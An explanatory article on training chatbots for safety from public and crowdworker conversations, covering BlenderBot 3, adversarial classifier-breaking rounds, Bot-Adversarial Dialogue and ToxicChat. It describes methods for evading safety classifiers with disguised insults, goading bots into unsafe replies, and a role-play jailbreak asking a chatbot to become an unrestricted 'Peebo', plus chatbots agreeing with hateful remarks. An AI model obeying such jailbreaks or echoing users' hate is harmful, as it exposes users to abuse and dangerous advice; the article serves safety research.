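# Learning from public conversations to make chatbots safer, and where laboratory data falls short

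## How a chatbot can learn from conversations

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a language model, a neural network that estimates how probable each possible next word is given the text so far, and builds a reply by choosing one probable word after another. Developers shape how the model converses by training it on conversations. Some of the training material is controlled data, which consists of conversations or labels that people are paid to produce while following a researcher's instructions. These people are often crowdworkers, who write or judge messages through an online platform. Other conversations are in-the-wild data, which come from members of the public who use a deployed chatbot without being paid or given a task. Researchers call these people organic users.

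Search engines have long improved by learning from what their users do. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, argued that language models could improve in the same way. Their paper is about BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in 2022, and it remains the fullest published record of a chatbot learning from members of the public. But people send a chatbot abuse as well as real questions, and a model can learn from either.

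### Fine-tuning and the conversation log

Developers train a dialogue model in stages. They first pre-train it to predict text from a very large collection. For the chatbots of about 2020, that collection could include Reddit threads, Twitter exchanges and film subtitles, according to *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021), a survey of what can go wrong with such systems. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset to teach it particular conversational skills.

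A fine-tuning example has a context, meaning the conversation so far, and a target, meaning the message that the model should learn to produce next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the target becomes more probable in that context. If the context is $x$ and the target consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, a token being a word or a piece of one, then training minimises the loss

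$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The sum includes only the target. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), developers usually set the loss to zero for everything except the assistant's replies, because the model should learn to answer questions, not predict them. If a user typed an insult, it therefore stays in the context without teaching the model to type insults, but the model does learn the reply that followed.

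Developers can build such examples from a deployed chatbot's logs. For each bot reply, the log holds the earlier conversation, the user message that prompted the reply, the reply itself, the user's next message and sometimes a rating. A rating, such as a thumbs up or down, is explicit feedback. Implicit feedback is a judgement that the developer infers from the user's next message, such as a correction or thanks. The code that Xu and colleagues released with their data turns one log into two training sets. Both use the conversation history as context, but the target is the bot's next message in one set and the human's in the other.

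### Three uses of one exchange

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can eat rice left on the counter overnight. The chatbot says yes, because cooking killed all the bacteria. She replies that this is wrong and that her brother got food poisoning that way. The chatbot apologises and advises her to throw the rice out, because some bacterial spores survive boiling. A developer who finds this exchange in a log can use it in three ways.

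**Imitating a turn.** The chatbot's corrected advice is a good target for the model to imitate, with the three earlier turns as context. But plain imitation doesn't distinguish the corrected advice from the chatbot's original answer, so the model would also learn to give advice that could cause food poisoning.

The developer could also train the model to imitate the user. This works when both sides of a conversation do the same kind of talking. Xu and colleagues cite LIGHT, a text-based role-playing game in which people and models both play characters, where training on the players' messages brought large gains. The method fails when people ask for help and the chatbot answers. For example, a model trained on the user's half of the rice conversation would respond to a request for help by complaining about its brother.

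A chatbot can learn from a user's judgement of its answer. A complaint is evidence that the answer was bad, so a developer can label it as bad and train the model to make that answer less probable in that context, while making well-received answers more probable. This method uses the user's words only to rate the answer and doesn't train the model to write them.

Such verdicts are uncommon. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public dataset of people's conversations with ChatGPT. About 82 percent expressed no judgement of the preceding reply, and 17 percent contained negative feedback, such as pointing out an error. Some of the negative feedback was unjustified because users were complaining after the model had correctly refused a sensitive request. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) also describes feedback in these logs as often implicit and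 noisy, with several judgements mixed into one message.

Developers can make up for the scarcity of ratings with a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to predict whether people would judge a reply good or bad. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier that labelled replies as good or bad. It could label every turn in the log, including the great majority that no user had rated. It could also correct mistaken ratings, although Xu and colleagues note that it might make some correct labels wrong.

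Many reward models instead learn from comparisons between two replies to the same message. Each reply gets a score, and the model treats the probability that people prefer a reply with score $r$ to one with score $r'$ as

$$\frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{r'}}.$$

A reply with a score of 2 would thus win against a reply with a score of 1 about 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), developers first fine-tune the language model to follow instructions, then train the reward model on human feedback, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards replies that score highly. The language model is then only as good as the reward model's scoring, so judgements from trolls (users who send toxic messages or deliberately false feedback) can make its replies worse.

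**Keeping only the prompt.** The developer can also keep only the question about the rice and get a new answer from another source. This is now a common way of using public conversations. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open language model fine-tuned partly on user prompts from WildChat. Where a dataset's answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the model's developers replaced them with answers from GPT-4.1. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 302,406 WildChat examples among some 2.1 million for fine-tuning, or about one in seven. A further 30,248 went into the next stage, where the model learns from about 150,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.

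A developer can learn from a prompt without any user's opinion of the answers, by having the model answer it several times and comparing the results. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) does this with a set of safety prompts. The model produces three answers to each harmful request, and if at least one is a natural refusal and another is unsafe, the two form a training pair with the refusal as the preferred answer.

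Developers can also use prompts from conversations to test a chatbot. Xu and colleagues took 213 conversations that their reward model had not been trained on, had the old and new versions of their chatbot continue them, and asked crowdworkers to judge the continuations. One advantage of this kind of test is that real people wrote the prompts.

### What makes a reply unsafe

The bad answer about the rice contains no rude words, so a check for offensive language would probably miss it. Dinan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safety failure in dialogue, only one of which mainly concerns language.

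In the Instigator effect, the system itself produces harmful content. It is also called the Tay effect, after the chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 for its offensive messages. Whether content is harmful can depend on the listener. For example, one chatbot read out a news item announcing that Santa Claus was definitely dead, which is a problem only if the listener is a child.

The Yea-sayer effect occurs when a chatbot fails to respond properly to harmful content from the user, typically by agreeing with it. "I agree with you!" is harmless on its own but unsafe as a reply to a hateful remark. In an experiment that Dinan and colleagues cite, a researcher told Microsoft's chatbot Zo that women exaggerate their problems at work, and Zo's reply began "Heck women". The same tendency could lead a chatbot to agree with a user who talks about self-harm.

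In the Impostor effect, the system gives unsafe advice in a situation where bad advice can injure or kill, such as a medical question, an expression of intent to self-harm, or a fire. In an example that Dinan and colleagues take from a study of voice assistants, a participant told Siri that he was taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, and asked how many drinks he could have that night. Siri set an alarm for ten o'clock, labelled with his back pain, and he concluded that he could drink until ten. The study's researchers rated the potential harm as death. The rice answer is a less serious example of the same effect.

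Cleaning up the training data helps mostly with the Instigator effect. Dinan and colleagues report an earlier experiment in which a model trained on filtered data became less offensive but still responded inappropriately when users abused it. To avoid agreeing with a bigot or giving a patient bad advice, a system has to recognise what kind of situation it is in. Real conversations are especially useful for safety work because these failures arise in response to what users bring up, which the logs record.

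### Safety classifiers and distribution shift

Many chatbots also have a safety classifier, a separate model that labels a message safe or unsafe. A developer can run it on the user's message or the chatbot's draft reply, and substitute a stock response if either is labelled unsafe. The developer can also run it over stored logs to decide which conversations are fit for training. A safety classifier has a narrower purpose than a reward model, which should also give low scores to replies that are safe but bad, such as a remark about tennis in answer to a question about income tax.

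Both kinds of model suffer from distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Crowdworkers following instructions may choose different topics from the public, and Xu and colleagues warn that a system trained only on crowdworkers' data may not stay safe with real users. The public's behaviour can also change. Before launching BlenderBot 3, Meta tested it on a small group of people reached through advertisements and saw few hostile conversations. Within days of the launch and its press coverage, the chatbot had a different crowd of users, many more of whom brought up divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive. Data from real users can therefore also go out of date or represent the wrong users.

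### BlenderBot 3 and BlenderBot 3x

Meta released BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022 as a public demonstration for adults in the United States. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters, and ParlAI's project page, *BlenderBot 3*, also lists versions with 3 billion and 30 billion. Meta built the largest version from its language model OPT-175B and fine-tuned it on crowdsourced data. The chatbot can search the internet and keep a long-term memory of earlier conversation. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and could explain a thumbs down by choosing a reason such as off-topic or nonsensical. A safety classifier replaced replies it flagged as unsafe with a stock response.

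BlenderBot 3x, which Xu and colleagues presented in June 2023, is a version of the chatbot trained further on data from the demonstration. Both versions start from the same OPT-175B model, so comparing them is a reasonably clean test of what the public's conversations added. Meta also published more than 353,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, after removing identifying details. These contain about 6.2 million messages and were released with over 155,000 pieces of feedback.

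### The two expectations

Meta hoped that public use would make its chatbot safer. Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), argued that researchers cannot predict or simulate every conversation in a laboratory, and that the public has to use a chatbot before anyone learns how it really fails. It also claimed that initial experiments already showed the model becoming safer as more people interacted with it. But Meta was describing its own product, and the public demonstration had not yet produced the data that could test this claim.

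The same announcement acknowledged the opposite risk, that some users would use toxic language and the chatbot might mimic it. Offensive replies appeared within days. Joelle Pineau, who ran fundamental AI research at Meta, called them painful to see but defended public demonstrations as necessary for building robust systems. She reported that users had flagged 0.11 percent of the replies in their feedback as inappropriate. That figure leaves out any offensive replies that nobody flagged, and users who set out to provoke such replies had little reason to flag them. Fortune (2022) observed that offensive output had ended Tay but that people now saw it as necessary for the chatbot's training, a change it considered reasonable.

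How much each expectation matters depends on how the developer uses the log. A model that imitates users can repeat their abuse. If it learns from their judgements instead, trolls can corrupt it by praising the wrong answers, even if it never copies their words. Trolls have the least influence if the developer keeps only the prompts, though they still affect which subjects the training covers. Discarding every hostile conversation would remove that influence, but it would also hide failures that the developer needs to see, such as a chatbot insulting a user who goaded it. Xu and colleagues therefore expected hostile conversations to be useful for training alongside the friendly ones, even though they contain abuse that the model should not copy.

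## Safety data written by paid workers, and how it fares with real users

A chatbot that has not launched has no hostile conversations to learn from, so a developer who wants a safety classifier ready on the first day has to get hostile messages elsewhere, often by paying people to write them. The classifier used with BlenderBot 3 in August 2022 was trained on Wikipedia comments and two datasets that Facebook's AI researchers had commissioned from crowdworkers in 2019 and 2020. The public demonstration therefore tested how well those workers had anticipated real users.

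### Writing messages that fool a classifier

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, built a classifier in repeated rounds so that it would hold up against people trying to get round it. They first fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, on Wikipedia Toxic Comments, a set of nearly 150,000 messages from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. About a tenth of these messages are offensive. They call this first classifier $A_0$.

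Crowdworkers then attacked $A_0$ by trying to write messages that they considered offensive but that it would mark as safe. "Offensive" meant unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone the writer had just met online. The interface immediately showed workers whether an attack had succeeded, allowed a second try, and kept a score out of five that did not affect pay. Half the time it also suggested a topic, such as Gouda cheese or Arnold Schwarzenegger, to vary the attacks.

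The researchers collected 1,000 successful attacks and trained a new classifier, $A_1$, on these and the Wikipedia comments. In the second round a message had to fool both $A_0$ and $A_1$, and in the third both $A_0$ and $A_2$. For comparison, the researchers also collected offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to fool. They gathered 3,000 offensive messages of each kind.

Dinan and colleagues mixed each group with 27,000 safe messages from ConvAI2, an existing collection of conversations in which pairs of crowdworkers get to know each other by discussing their interests. Two workers checked every safe message. This produced an adversarial set and a standard set of 30,000 messages each, in which only the offensive 10 percent was newly written.

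Having an opponent changed what people wrote. About 18 percent of the standard offensive messages contained profanity, compared with 2.6 percent in the first adversarial round and 1.2 percent in the third. Workers instead used negation and figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive. Annotators examined 100 messages of each kind and found bullying in 60 of the standard messages and 28 of the adversarial ones. They found attacks on protected groups in 16 of the standard messages and 25 of the adversarial ones.

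The researchers scored their classifiers by F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged messages that are truly unsafe) with recall $R$ (the share of unsafe messages that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Accuracy would be misleading on these sets. A classifier that labeled every message safe would be right 90 percent of the time, but its F1 would be zero because it would find no unsafe messages.

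$A_0$ scored zero on the adversarial set by design, since every offensive message in it had already fooled $A_0$. A classifier trained on all the standard messages had an F1 of 88.0 on the standard set but only 41.8 on the adversarial set. $A_3$, trained on all three rounds of attacks, scored 67.6 on the adversarial set and still reached 83.7 on the standard set. The gap between these two classifiers was largest on the third-round attacks, where the standard classifier scored 13.7 and $A_3$ scored 59.9. Workers' scores also reflected the improvement, falling from an average of 4.56 out of five in the first round to 1.6 in the third.

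The more robust model, $A_3$, also flagged more harmless comments than $A_0$. On Wikipedia comments, recall rose from 81.5 percent for $A_0$ to 86.1 percent for $A_3$, but precision fell from 85.3 to 71.4 percent, which means more than a quarter of the comments that $A_3$ flagged were harmless.

Workers also got past the classifiers by using the preceding conversation to imply something offensive without saying it, a weakness that more rounds of this kind would not have fixed. Dinan and colleagues showed them part of a ConvAI2 conversation and asked for an offensive reply that $A_0$ and $A_3$ would both pass. The average score went back up to 2.89. In one example, a worker answers a speaker who says she loves to read with "reading the menu doesnt count". After training on 3,000 such replies, the best classifier scored 66.4 when it received the preceding conversation and 59.0 when it received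 only the last message.

### Goading a chatbot

People wrote every message in the 2019 collection, so it contains no examples of a chatbot going wrong. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers attack chatbots, and called the resulting dataset Bot-Adversarial Dialogue (BAD).

In each conversation, a worker talked to a bot for 14 turns, trying to provoke an unsafe reply while keeping the conversation natural. After each reply, the worker marked it as safe or unsafe and guessed how much of the population would object to it, from almost nobody to more than half. Three other people then checked the labels. The researchers collected 5,784 conversations containing nearly 79,000 messages. About 40 percent of the messages were offensive, and bots wrote a third of those. Nearly all the bots were versions of an early BlenderBot with 2.7 billion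 parameters, several with safety measures already added.

Most workers began by swearing at the bot. Existing classifiers could catch that easily, so the data was of little use. Xu and colleagues (2020) rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive subjects, and the bots then produced more unsafe replies even though the workers' own messages became cleaner. The bots gave offensive replies to about a third of offensive messages, but also to 12.9 percent of inoffensive ones. Each further message in a conversation raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 15 percent, which they attribute to workers learning the weaknesses of the particular bot they were talking to.

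Training on BAD made the classifier much better at detecting attacks of this type. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments and the 2019 collection had an F1 of 60.7 on BAD's test conversations. Adding BAD's training conversations raised this to 80.8 and lowered the score on each older test set by no more than two points. Most of the gain came from the attacks themselves, since a version given only single messages still scored 78.3.

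The researchers then tested classifiers with the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, which changed the subject whenever a classifier flagged a message. People judged the chatbot's replies in 180 adversarial conversations held back from training. Without a classifier, 55.0 percent of the replies were safe. The 2019 team's classifier raised this to 78.2 percent, a newer classifier trained on the same 2019 data raised it to 87.2 percent, and the classifier trained on BAD raised it to 94.4 percent. The chatbot was about as engaging with a classifier as without one, and it changed the subject in only 0.3 percent of its replies in ordinary conversation.

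These results come from test conversations collected through the same crowdworking task as the training data, so the classifier had already seen the workers' tactics. Xu and colleagues (2020) still argued that BAD's test conversations were the closest available match to deployment, because they were between people and bots. They concluded that a classifier trained on BAD was the most likely to succeed in real use.

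### The case for controlled data

The main advantage of paying people to provoke a chatbot is that they produce failures quickly. About 9,000 of the bot replies in BAD, nearly a quarter, are offensive. In the BlenderBot 3 demonstration, crowdworkers judged only 1.1 percent of the bot's messages inappropriate, according to Xu and colleagues (2023). At that rate, a developer would have to label more than 800,000 messages to find as many failures as BAD contains. Part of the difference is that BlenderBot 3 had a safety classifier, while some of the bots in BAD had none. Even so, a developer who needs thousands of examples of a rare harm usually won't get them by waiting for them to appear in public conversations.

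Researchers can also collect controlled data before launch and use it to target specific problems. In 2019, the workers attacked the newest classifier in each round, so their examples concentrated on its remaining weaknesses.

Consent is also simpler with crowdworkers, who know when they accept a writing task that someone else will use the text. The insults they invent reveal little about them. Members of the public may mention their health, employer or family, so Meta needed their permission and had to clean the logs before releasing them.

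Paid annotators also give more dependable labels than a single user's click, since several people answer the same question under the same instructions. But offensiveness is partly a matter of opinion, and extra annotators don't remove that. Xu and colleagues (2020) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement they observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement they would expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Their annotators reached 0.53 on whether a message was offensive and 0.41 on which type of offence it contained. That is normal for this kind of work (the figure for the Wikipedia comments is 0.45), but it means that a fair number of labels in these datasets could have gone the other way.

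Older controlled data remained useful to Meta after it had real conversations. The reward model for BlenderBot 3x, trained on crowdworkers' labels and users' ratings, distinguished safe messages from unsafe ones with 87.6 percent accuracy. Because safety failures were too rare in the logs, Xu and colleagues (2023) added several existing safety datasets, most of them written by crowdworkers, and accuracy rose to 98.2 percent. However, the test messages came from the standard 2019 set, and the added data included training messages from that set, so the gain is better evidence of how the model handles crowdworkers' insults than of how it handles the public's. Accuracy on the model's main task, distinguishing good replies from bad ones in the demonstration, fell from 89.2 to 87.5 percent.

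### What the workers' tasks leave out

The annotators for BAD all spoke English and lived in the United States. Xu and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that this is a narrow viewpoint, and that requiring several people to agree on a label can hide messages that offend only a minority. Workers who did well at provoking a bot in their first session were more likely to return, so the dataset leans towards the methods of people who were good at the task and liked it. The researchers welcomed this because it made data collection more efficient. It is useful for finding weaknesses, but it makes the attackers less like the public.

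Both tasks also concentrate on offensiveness, so they help little with the Impostor effect, where the danger is bad advice. The 2020 team asked pairs of crowdworkers to discuss politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, or sex and relationships, then ran a safety classifier over the resulting 1,811 messages. It flagged 9.6 percent. Most of the rest were presumably inoffensive, so the classifier was right to pass them. But a classifier of this kind would give little warning that a user had started asking for medical advice, so the researchers had to train a separate topic classifier for that.

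The safe messages in the 2019 collection are a less obvious problem, because they come from strangers making small talk under instructions not to be toxic. An existing safety classifier flagged 3.9 percent of the human messages in ConvAI2, against 16.5 percent in a sample from Reddit. A classifier whose safe examples are mostly small talk and Wikipedia discussions gets little training on harmless messages about violence or sex, and may flag them. The rates of needless subject changes in ordinary conversation fit this explanation. The 2019 team's classifier made the chatbot change the subject in 4.9 percent of its replies, compared with 0.3 percent for two later classifiers. One of these was trained on BAD, where safe and unsafe messages come from the same tense conversations, and the other's training data also included Reddit. The later classifiers had better pre-training as well, however,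 so the training examples may not account for the whole difference.

Researchers also choose what share of the messages is unsafe, and this affects the scores. If a share $\pi$ of messages is unsafe, and the classifier wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones, its precision is

$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)f}.$$

A classifier that catches 80 percent of unsafe messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones has an F1 of about 85 when 40 percent of messages are unsafe, as in BAD, but only about 65 when 7 percent are. F1 should therefore drop somewhat when a classifier moves from crowdworkers' attacks to real traffic. Recall doesn't depend on the share of unsafe messages, so a fall in recall is better evidence that the public's unsafe messages differ from the crowdworkers'.

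### Testing detectors on real prompts

*TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested a range of toxicity detectors on a random sample of the opening messages that people sent to the online demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, between 30 March and 12 April 2023. Four of the researchers labelled the messages themselves instead of using crowdworkers, because the messages might contain personal information, a problem that controlled data avoids.

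In a trial on 720 messages, the four labellers agreed 96 percent of the time. Only about 7 percent of the messages were toxic, and two people who each marked 7 percent of messages as toxic at random would agree about 87 percent of the time, so the result is less of an improvement on the agreement in BAD than it seems. To save work, the researchers let an automatic tool set aside messages that were almost certainly harmless. They estimated from the trial that this would miss one toxic message in 48. The finished dataset has 10,166 prompts, half for training and half for testing. Of these, 7.1 percent are toxic and 1.75 percent are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules.

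Two of the detectors, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool, were widely used services. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Perspective scores a text for attributes such as toxicity and insult, while OpenAI's tool assigns it to policy categories such as hate and violence. Lin and colleagues also trained a small language model, RoBERTa, separately on each of six older datasets, on all six combined, and on ToxicChat. All figures are percentages, and each figure for a trained model is an average of five runs.

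| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 90.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 84.3 | 11.7 | 20.6 | 10.5 |
| Trained on film reviews | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on tweets | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 7.9 |
| Trained on online comments | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| Trained on machine-written text | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 80.0 |
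| Trained on web text | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| Trained on ConvAbuse | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3 |
| Trained on all six combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| Trained on ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

The two services were usually right when they flagged a message, but OpenAI's tool missed 88 percent of the toxic prompts and Perspective missed 97 percent. The low share of toxic prompts can't explain this, because the miss rate is calculated only from toxic prompts. One explanation is that people state their views on social media but ask chatbots questions and give them instructions. A polite request for something vile contains few of the signals that Perspective learned from comments on sites such as Wikipedia.

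The cut-off also explains some of the missed toxicity. Lin and colleagues used each service's recommended setting, which for Perspective means flagging a text only if it scores at least 0.7. Higher scores generally went with more toxicity, so a lower cut-off would have caught more of it, but no cut-off in the trial cleanly separated toxic prompts from harmless ones. OpenAI had trained its tool partly on real users' data from its own services, yet the tool still missed most of the toxic prompts that Vicuna's users sent.

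The comparison between training sets is cleaner because the model stays the same. The best of the six, ConvAbuse, is drawn from conversations with chatbots, which suggests that a dataset's setting matters more than its size. However, its scores had a standard deviation of 8 points between runs, so its lead over web text may be due to chance. Adding the other five datasets produced a lower average score than ConvAbuse alone. Data from the wrong setting may make a classifier miss cases it needs to catch.

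The model trained on ToxicChat had advantages that a developer wouldn't have with a new product. Its training and test prompts came from the same chatbot in the same two weeks, and the same four people labelled them. Its score of 72.1 shows how much this similarity helps, but doesn't measure how well the model would do with another chatbot's users.

Jailbreaks are the clearest example of what older datasets lacked. In one example, the user asks the chatbot to pretend to be Peebo, a fictional bot with no ethical restrictions. Nothing in the request is rude. The crowdworkers of 2019 and 2020 were trying to get insults past a classifier or make a chatbot say offensive things, so they had little reason to write elaborate instructions like this. The model trained on all six older datasets caught about 5 percent of jailbreaks. The one trained on machine-written text caught 80 percent, but four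 out of five of the prompts it flagged were harmless, so it may have been flagging almost anything unusual.

ToxicChat shows that toxicity data from other settings transfers badly to chatbots. None of the six datasets consists of attacks written by paid workers, so the paper does not test Build it Break it Fix it or BAD directly.

### Moderation models since 2023

The detectors in that comparison are now old. According to *Opir* (2026), most current safety classifiers are general-purpose language models that developers have adapted for moderation, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. ToxicChat remains a standard test for them. *ConsisGuard* (2026) uses it as one of five sets for detecting harmful prompts, and *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) includes it among eight safety benchmarks but misleadingly calls its queries adversarial prompts. About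 93 percent of them are ordinary harmless requests, and a large part of the test is whether a classifier avoids flagging those.

Scores for the newer models vary widely. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) compared models across more than ten languages. Llama Guard 4 averaged 63.3, below its predecessor Llama Guard 3 at 75.2. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, averaged 80.1, and Google's ShieldGemma averaged 86.0. The largest Qwen3Guard averaged either 87.1 or 78.9, depending on a setting. These aren't ToxicChat scores, so they don't show how much of the 2023 gap has closed.

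Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes differ only in how they treat controversial messages, which strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode counts as safe. In the *YuFeng-XGuard* comparison, the 4-billion-parameter version scored an average of 7 points higher in loose mode. But on RTP-LX, a multilingual test of harmful prompts, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that the same version scored 13 to 44 points higher in strict mode, depending on the language.

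A classifier can score badly on new data because the people who labelled that data used a different threshold for what counts as toxic. This may explain some of the poor results on ToxicChat. A developer can correct for a different threshold by changing a setting, but a classifier that misses jailbreaks because its training data contained none needs new examples.

### Retraining BlenderBot's safety classifier

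Unlike ToxicChat, BlenderBot 3 provides a direct test. Meta trained its first safety classifier on Wikipedia comments, BAD, and the standard and adversarial sets from 2019. After the demonstration, crowdworkers labelled about 23,000 messages from the logs for quality and safety. Meta then retrained the classifier on the older data and labelled messages from the demonstration. Xu and colleagues (2023) compared the two versions' F1 scores on unsafe messages.

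| Test set | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 demonstration | 51.42 | 98.44 |
| Bot-Adversarial Dialogue | 80.48 | 80.49 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.96 | 84.36 |
| Build it Break it Fix it, standard | 93.64 | 93.84 |
| Build it Break it Fix it, adversarial | 86.21 | 78.71 |

A classifier that scored between 80 and 94 on crowdworkers' data and Wikipedia comments scored only 51 on messages from the public. Training it on examples from the public almost doubled that score. Xu and colleagues (2023) attribute the difference to distribution shift between crowdworkers and organic users.

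But the old classifier had already filtered the bot's replies during the demonstration. If BlenderBot 3 drafted 1,000 unsafe replies and the classifier stopped 800, the logs would contain only the other 200. A test on those logs would show the classifier catching none of the bot's unsafe replies, even though it had caught 80 percent of them. The researchers acknowledge this problem in a note to their results. The score of 51.42 therefore understates how well the crowdworkers' data had prepared the classifier, by an amount that can't be calculated from the published figures.

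The score shows that the problem is only partial. The old classifier would have scored zero on a test set containing only messages it had missed, as $A_0$ did on the 2019 adversarial set. The demonstration's test set must therefore include unsafe messages that the classifier could catch. These were probably user messages, which stayed in the logs whether or not the classifier flagged them.

The new classifier's F1 of 98.44 also deserves some suspicion. It is remarkably high for a judgement on which trained annotators often disagree, and the same classifier reaches only about 80 on BAD, which it had also trained on. When testing their reward model, Xu and colleagues (2023) kept only messages on which all three annotators agreed. If they chose the classifier's test messages in the same way, they left out the difficult cases. The new classifier does catch many messages that the old one missed,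 and this improvement is valuable in the same way as those from the 2019 rounds, though here the public did the attacking. But the score doesn't show that the classifier would catch 98 percent of the unsafe messages users might send next.

A fairer comparison would test both classifiers on a random sample of unfiltered chatbot drafts, including replies that users never saw. Meta could have collected such a sample by storing each draft before the classifier screened it.

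The last row of the table suggests that retraining can make a classifier worse on an older test. Xu and colleagues (2023) write that safety on standard public datasets remained unaffected, which is true for three of the four older sets. On the adversarial set of 2019, however, F1 fell by 7.5 points, even though Meta had kept the older attacks in the training data when it added the public's messages. Chance could account for some of this drop, but when the 2019 team trained its best context-aware classifier five times, the scores had a standard deviation of only about 2 points. Crowdworkers wrote the messages in the 2019 set to be offensive without obvious offensive words, so the new classifier may be better at recognising what BlenderBot's users typed and worse at catching carefully disguised insults. The 2019 experiments had a similar trade-off, when training on disguised insults lowered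 the classifier's score on Wikipedia comments from 83.3 to 78.0.

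## How conversations are collected from the public

How a developer collects conversations from the public partly determines what a chatbot can learn from them. The public messages that Meta used to retrain its safety classifier came from one website, with its own terms, rating buttons and publicity. A different design would have attracted different people, and might have changed how the same people behaved.

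### BlenderBot 3's website

Visitors to BlenderBot 3's website first saw a page that described the research and asked them to accept its terms. According to Meta AI's technical report on the chatbot, the terms allowed the company to release selected conversations for research. Users also promised to leave out personal information such as names and phone numbers. During the chat, a checkbox read "Share your anonymized conversation to help AI research". It was ticked by default, so users had to untick it to keep their conversation private.

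When a user gave a thumbs down and chose a reason, the chatbot apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better, so the user could write a correction. In their 2023 paper on BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues report that 31 percent of users gave at least one thumbs up or down, but only about 4 percent of the chatbot's messages got a rating.

Rating a message can interrupt the conversation. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) studied how the design of BlenderBot 3's website affected its users. They paid 40 people $100 each for a 90-minute session, which began with 10 to 20 minutes of chatting while thinking aloud. Some participants found they had to turn their attention away from the chat to give a rating, and one said they wouldn't evaluate a chat until it was over. Ratings of single messages therefore probably come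 disproportionately from people who aren't absorbed in the conversation or are annoyed enough to interrupt it. Asking for one rating at the end would avoid the interruption, but the developer wouldn't know which reply the user had disliked.

Half of the participants saw a simple abstract face beside the chat. They rated the chatbot more favourably than the other half did on all but one of the questions about the conversation and the chatbot, although most participants did not think the face had affected them. Behrooz and colleagues kept the face abstract because a more specific character would influence what people talked about. If the chatbot looked like a frog, for example, many people would talk to it about frogs, which would skew the dataset towards that topic.

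Xu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a friendly face can encourage friendly conversations, but the experiment doesn't show that. It measured what people thought of the chatbot and didn't compare how politely the two groups spoke to it. The participants were also being paid while a researcher listened, and few people would abuse a chatbot under those conditions.

### Advertising and press coverage

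Publicity also affects who talks to a chatbot. Xu and colleagues say that hostile conversations were rarer in BlenderBot 3's advertised test than after its launch, but they give no figures.

Meta AI's technical report gives figures for users the company recruited through a limited advertising push, apparently in the same test. Crowdworkers judged 31 percent of those users' messages to be bad, and 42 percent of the bad messages to be rude or inappropriate. Rude or inappropriate messages therefore made up about 13 percent of all their messages, compared with 10.3 percent in the months after the launch. On this measure the early users were no more polite than the later ones. The figures don't show that they were ruder, though, because the two samples may differ in other ways, such as which version of the chatbot people were talking to.

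Press coverage is a plausible reason why users talked more about Meta after the launch, since someone who has just read a news story about Meta's new chatbot is likely to ask it about Meta. The coverage may also have brought more abuse, but that link is less obvious and unproven. A developer could test it by recording whether each visitor came from an advertisement, a news article or a social media post, and comparing the conversations.

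### A game that scores its players

A person who opens a chatbot demonstration has little to do except see what the chatbot says, and provoking it is one way to find out. LIGHT, the role-playing game mentioned earlier, gives people another task. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) describes the game, which puts a human player and a language model in a medieval fantasy setting and gives each of them a character with a name and a backstory. After each has sent six messages, the player can move to a new place, wait for a new character, switch roles or stop.

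After each message, the player receives a score for acting. A model ranks the player's line among lines from the training data by how likely each is in that conversation. A line in the top 2,000 earns two stars, one in the top 1,000 earns three, and one in the top 100 earns four. The stars count towards badges and a place on a public leaderboard.

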